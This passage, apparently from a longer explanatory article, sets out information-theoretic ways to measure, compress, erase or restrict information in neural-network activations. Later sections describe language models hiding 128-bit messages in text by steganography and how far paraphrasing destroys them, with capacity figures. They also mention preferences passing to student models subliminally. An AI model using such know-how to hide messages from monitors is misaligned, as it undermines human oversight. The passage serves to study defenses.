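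Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is much harder. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that injectivity guarantees that only one prompt matches the activation, but not that there is an efficient way to compute it. Badger's decoders recovered very little of a long text from its final activation.

The theorem also assumes unlimited numerical precision. A 65,536-bit activation has fewer possible values than there are 3,900-token prompts, so some long prompts must share an activation. But for prompts that a model does distinguish, the exact measure always shows that the activation holds everything in the prompt, so it can't show whether one model carries more surplus than another or whether an attempt to remove surplus has worked.

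### Measuring what a reader can use

Usable information avoids this problem by counting only what a chosen kind of reader can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* gives the example of intercepted coded messages. They contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans in the exact sense, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing about those plans. Decoding the messages creates usable information, even though no processing can increase exact information. Similarly, a later layer can make a colour readable to a linear probe that couldn't read it from an earlier layer.

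Usable information is also easier to estimate than exact information. If the readers are simple enough, the error typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples. Goldfeld and colleagues proved a guarantee for estimates of exact information in networks with added noise, but satisfying it in one experiment would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

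To measure surplus this way, researchers can train two classifiers to predict the colour of an object. One gets only the model's answer, and the other gets the answer and the activation. The second classifier's improvement over the first is the usable information about colour that the activation adds to the answer. Garg describes a 2021 study by Hewitt and colleagues that used this kind of comparison to find what deeper layers add to word embeddings. The layers added more than had been suggested by earlier studies, which tested the layers and embeddings separately.

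This approach measures only the property the researchers choose. If nobody thinks to ask about the sofa, the estimate will not include it.

### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied bottleneck theory to whole language models. They treat the preceding text as the input and the following text as the target. They use a soft version of binning, in which they scale each activation to the same length and assign it partly to each of a set of random directions, according to how closely it points that way.

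OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through the two phases that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. Information about the following text rose first, and information about the preceding text then fell slowly for most of training. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but lost little information about the preceding text in the second. Across 47 open models, those with more information about the following text per bit about the preceding text scored higher on benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

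These results are compatible with injectivity, because the method treats activations that point in nearly the same direction as nearly identical, while the theorem counts any difference. Activations could also still hold plenty of information that the task doesn't require. Conklin and colleagues measured information about single tokens and sequences of up to four tokens, averaged over 10,000 samples of web text, and they use the estimates only for comparisons. A PIN in one prompt would hardly affect such an average. The text that follows a prompt can also be about anything in the prompt, so a model that was perfectly compressed for predicting that text would still hold many details that a particular question doesn't require.

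### Compressing during training

To penalise surplus information in training, developers need a quantity they can compute. A variational bottleneck uses an upper bound on I(Z;X), the information the activation holds about the input. For each input, the network produces a mean and a spread instead of a fixed activation, then samples the activation from that distribution. Training penalises the network for how far each distribution departs from a reference distribution that is the same for every input. If they all matched the reference, the activation would hold no information about the input.

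The random noise removes the information. Suppose the network stores the shape as −1 or 1 and the colour as 0.500 or 0.501, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Even the best possible reader would identify the colour correctly only 50.2 per cent of the time, but the shape almost every time. The penalty encourages the network to shrink differences that don't help with the answer until the noise hides them.

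Too much noise reduces accuracy on the task. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to networks that recognise handwritten digits, although their purpose was to measure information rather than remove it. The networks made about 50 errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. The more basic limitation is that the developer has to choose the target before training.

Concept bottleneck models restrict information in a way that people can inspect. A model that identifies birds, for example, first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. In practice, the concept values also carry other information, an effect researchers call concept leakage. For example, a score of 0.83 instead of 0.81 for "red wing" might help the model distinguish two species that both have red wings.

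In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the information the concept values hold about the image. The table shows results for four kinds of concept bottleneck model on photographs of birds, with and without one version of the penalty. Lower leakage scores are better.

| Model | Leakage within single concepts | Leakage across the whole set | Species identified correctly |
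|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, concepts and species trained together | 4.69 → 2.00 | 66.3 → 62.3 | 70.8% → 72.6% |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 → 2.57 | 64.2 → 59.8 | 71.8% → 73.4% |
| IntCEM | 8.74 → 6.07 | 75.4 → 71.3 | 75.9% → 77.3% |
| AR-CBM | 3.90 → 2.72 | 62.3 → 60.0 | 76.1% → 77.4% |

Leakage within single concepts fell by about a third to a half, but leakage across the whole set fell by only 4 to 7 per cent. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on the bird photographs, though some variants lost about a percentage point on another dataset. Making the model decide through concepts reduced accuracy more. An ordinary classifier identified 91.9 per cent of the birds, 14 percentage points more than the best concept model. On a third dataset, some concept models matched or beat the ordinary classifier, so the loss of accuracy depends on how well the chosen concepts suit the task.

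An incomplete list of concepts can also increase leakage. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the standard model's score for leakage within single concepts was 13.23 even with the penalty, nearly three times its score with the full list and no penalty. Information about the missing concepts apparently ended up in the ones that remained. A general-purpose model would need a list covering every question a user might ask, and any gap could cause the same problem.

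Reducing total information does not necessarily reduce leakage either. In some cases, the models without the penalty held less information about the image than those with it, yet leaked more. The researchers think these models had discarded details that the task needed.

### Erasing a named property

Linear concept erasure removes one chosen property from the activations of a trained model. In the simplest version, researchers remove a property such as colour by averaging the activations for red objects and for blue objects, then deleting the direction that separates the two averages. The two averages are then equal, so a linear probe trained to minimise prediction loss can do no better than give every object the same colour estimate.

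Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a sphere and −1 for a cube. As in the earlier example, three quarters of the spheres are red and three quarters of the cubes are blue. The average activation is then (1, 0.5) for red objects and (−1, −0.5) for blue ones. Deleting the direction between these averages leaves only the information in colour − 2 × shape:

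| Image | Share of all images | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 3/8 | −1 |
| Red cube | 1/8 | 3 |
| Blue sphere | 1/8 | −3 |
| Blue cube | 3/8 | 1 |

The average is now zero for both colours, so the linear probe has no difference in averages to use. But the four images still have four different values. A non-linear probe can identify the colour every time by learning that −1 and 3 mean red while −3 and 1 mean blue. The layers of a language model are also non-linear, so the model may still be able to use the property after erasure.

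Erasure has also damaged the information about shape. The sign of what remains still distinguishes spheres from cubes, but the second number in the activation for a red sphere has fallen from 1 to 0.4. Any later layer that reads shape from that number receives a weaker signal. Colour and shape are correlated in these images, so the deleted direction contained some of both.

Even a perfect method could not remove all information about colour without also removing the shape. If an activation held only the shape, a reader who guessed red for every sphere and blue for every cube would still be right about the colour three quarters of the time.

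Erasure can still be useful when a model's behaviour depends on one direction. Blank and colleagues blocked most subliminal learning of a preference this way, but they had to know the preference first.

### Restricting and rewriting the output

A company can also leave the activations unchanged and limit what outsiders see. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all but the top 20 logits, a probe predicted an object's colour less accurately, but still much better than chance.

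Showing only a model's chosen word can hide information that its activations contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) points out that if a model must choose between two words, its answer depends only on the difference between their logits. The answer can reveal no more than this difference, which in turn can reveal no more than the final activation. In one test, a model answered "yes" to all 1,703 items, so its answers revealed nothing about which items were valid, but probes on its activations could still distinguish valid from invalid items. Restricting the output therefore limits what a model expresses without changing the information in its activations.

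An observer can still estimate the logits from repeated replies, but only slowly. If a word appears in one reply in 100, estimating its probability to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 10,000 replies. For a word that appears once in a million replies, it takes about 100 million. Hiding logits therefore makes many leaks harder, though not impossible, to exploit. It also gives honest users less information about how confident the model is. The company has good reason to keep the logits, since they can reveal hidden messages that a reader of the text would miss.

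Paraphrasing can remove information carried by the choice of words. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* tested this on its own model, which hides 128-bit messages in text. A receiver got 12.8 per cent of the bits wrong when reading the original text, and 48.7 per cent wrong after Claude Haiku 4.5 had paraphrased it. The test used 13 paraphrasing prompts, ranging from requests for minimal edits to requests for complete restructuring.

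An error rate of 50 per cent means that the message is gone, because someone who flips a coin for each bit will also get half of them wrong. A rate of 100 per cent would leave the message intact, since the receiver could reverse every bit. If errors occur independently with probability e, the information that survives per bit is

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At a bit error rate of 12.8 per cent, each hidden bit carries about 0.45 bits of information, so roughly 57 of the original 128 bits of information get through. At 48.7 per cent, each hidden bit carries about 0.0005 bits, or 0.06 bits for the whole message. At that rate, a sender would need to hide about 2,000 bits to convey one reliably.

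Paraphrasing is less likely to remove information that lies in the content. A faithful paraphrase of a story about a lighthouse keeper is still about a lighthouse keeper, and a list of random numbers can't be reworded without changing it. The choice of paraphraser also matters. When a teacher model paraphrased text for its own student, the student still picked up some of the teacher's animal preferences. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors where exact wording matters, as in code or legal contracts.

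### Surplus that nobody has named

Measuring usable information and erasing a concept both require someone to name the target property in advance. Paraphrasing doesn't, but it changes only the text, not the activations. Only compression during training can remove unidentified information from the activations, and it requires the developer to specify the task instead of the property.

Discarding task-irrelevant information may be acceptable for a system with a single job. A spam filter can discard everything about a message that doesn't help it recognise spam, because nobody will later ask it who sent the message or what it was about. None of these methods removes unknown surplus information from a general-purpose model without making it worse at some of its other tasks.

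A possible compromise is to compress only once the question is known. Cho and colleagues' filters did something similar at the last token of a prompt and improved accuracy on some tasks but not others. But if the user may ask another question, the cache entries for earlier tokens must still contain the information that the filter removes.
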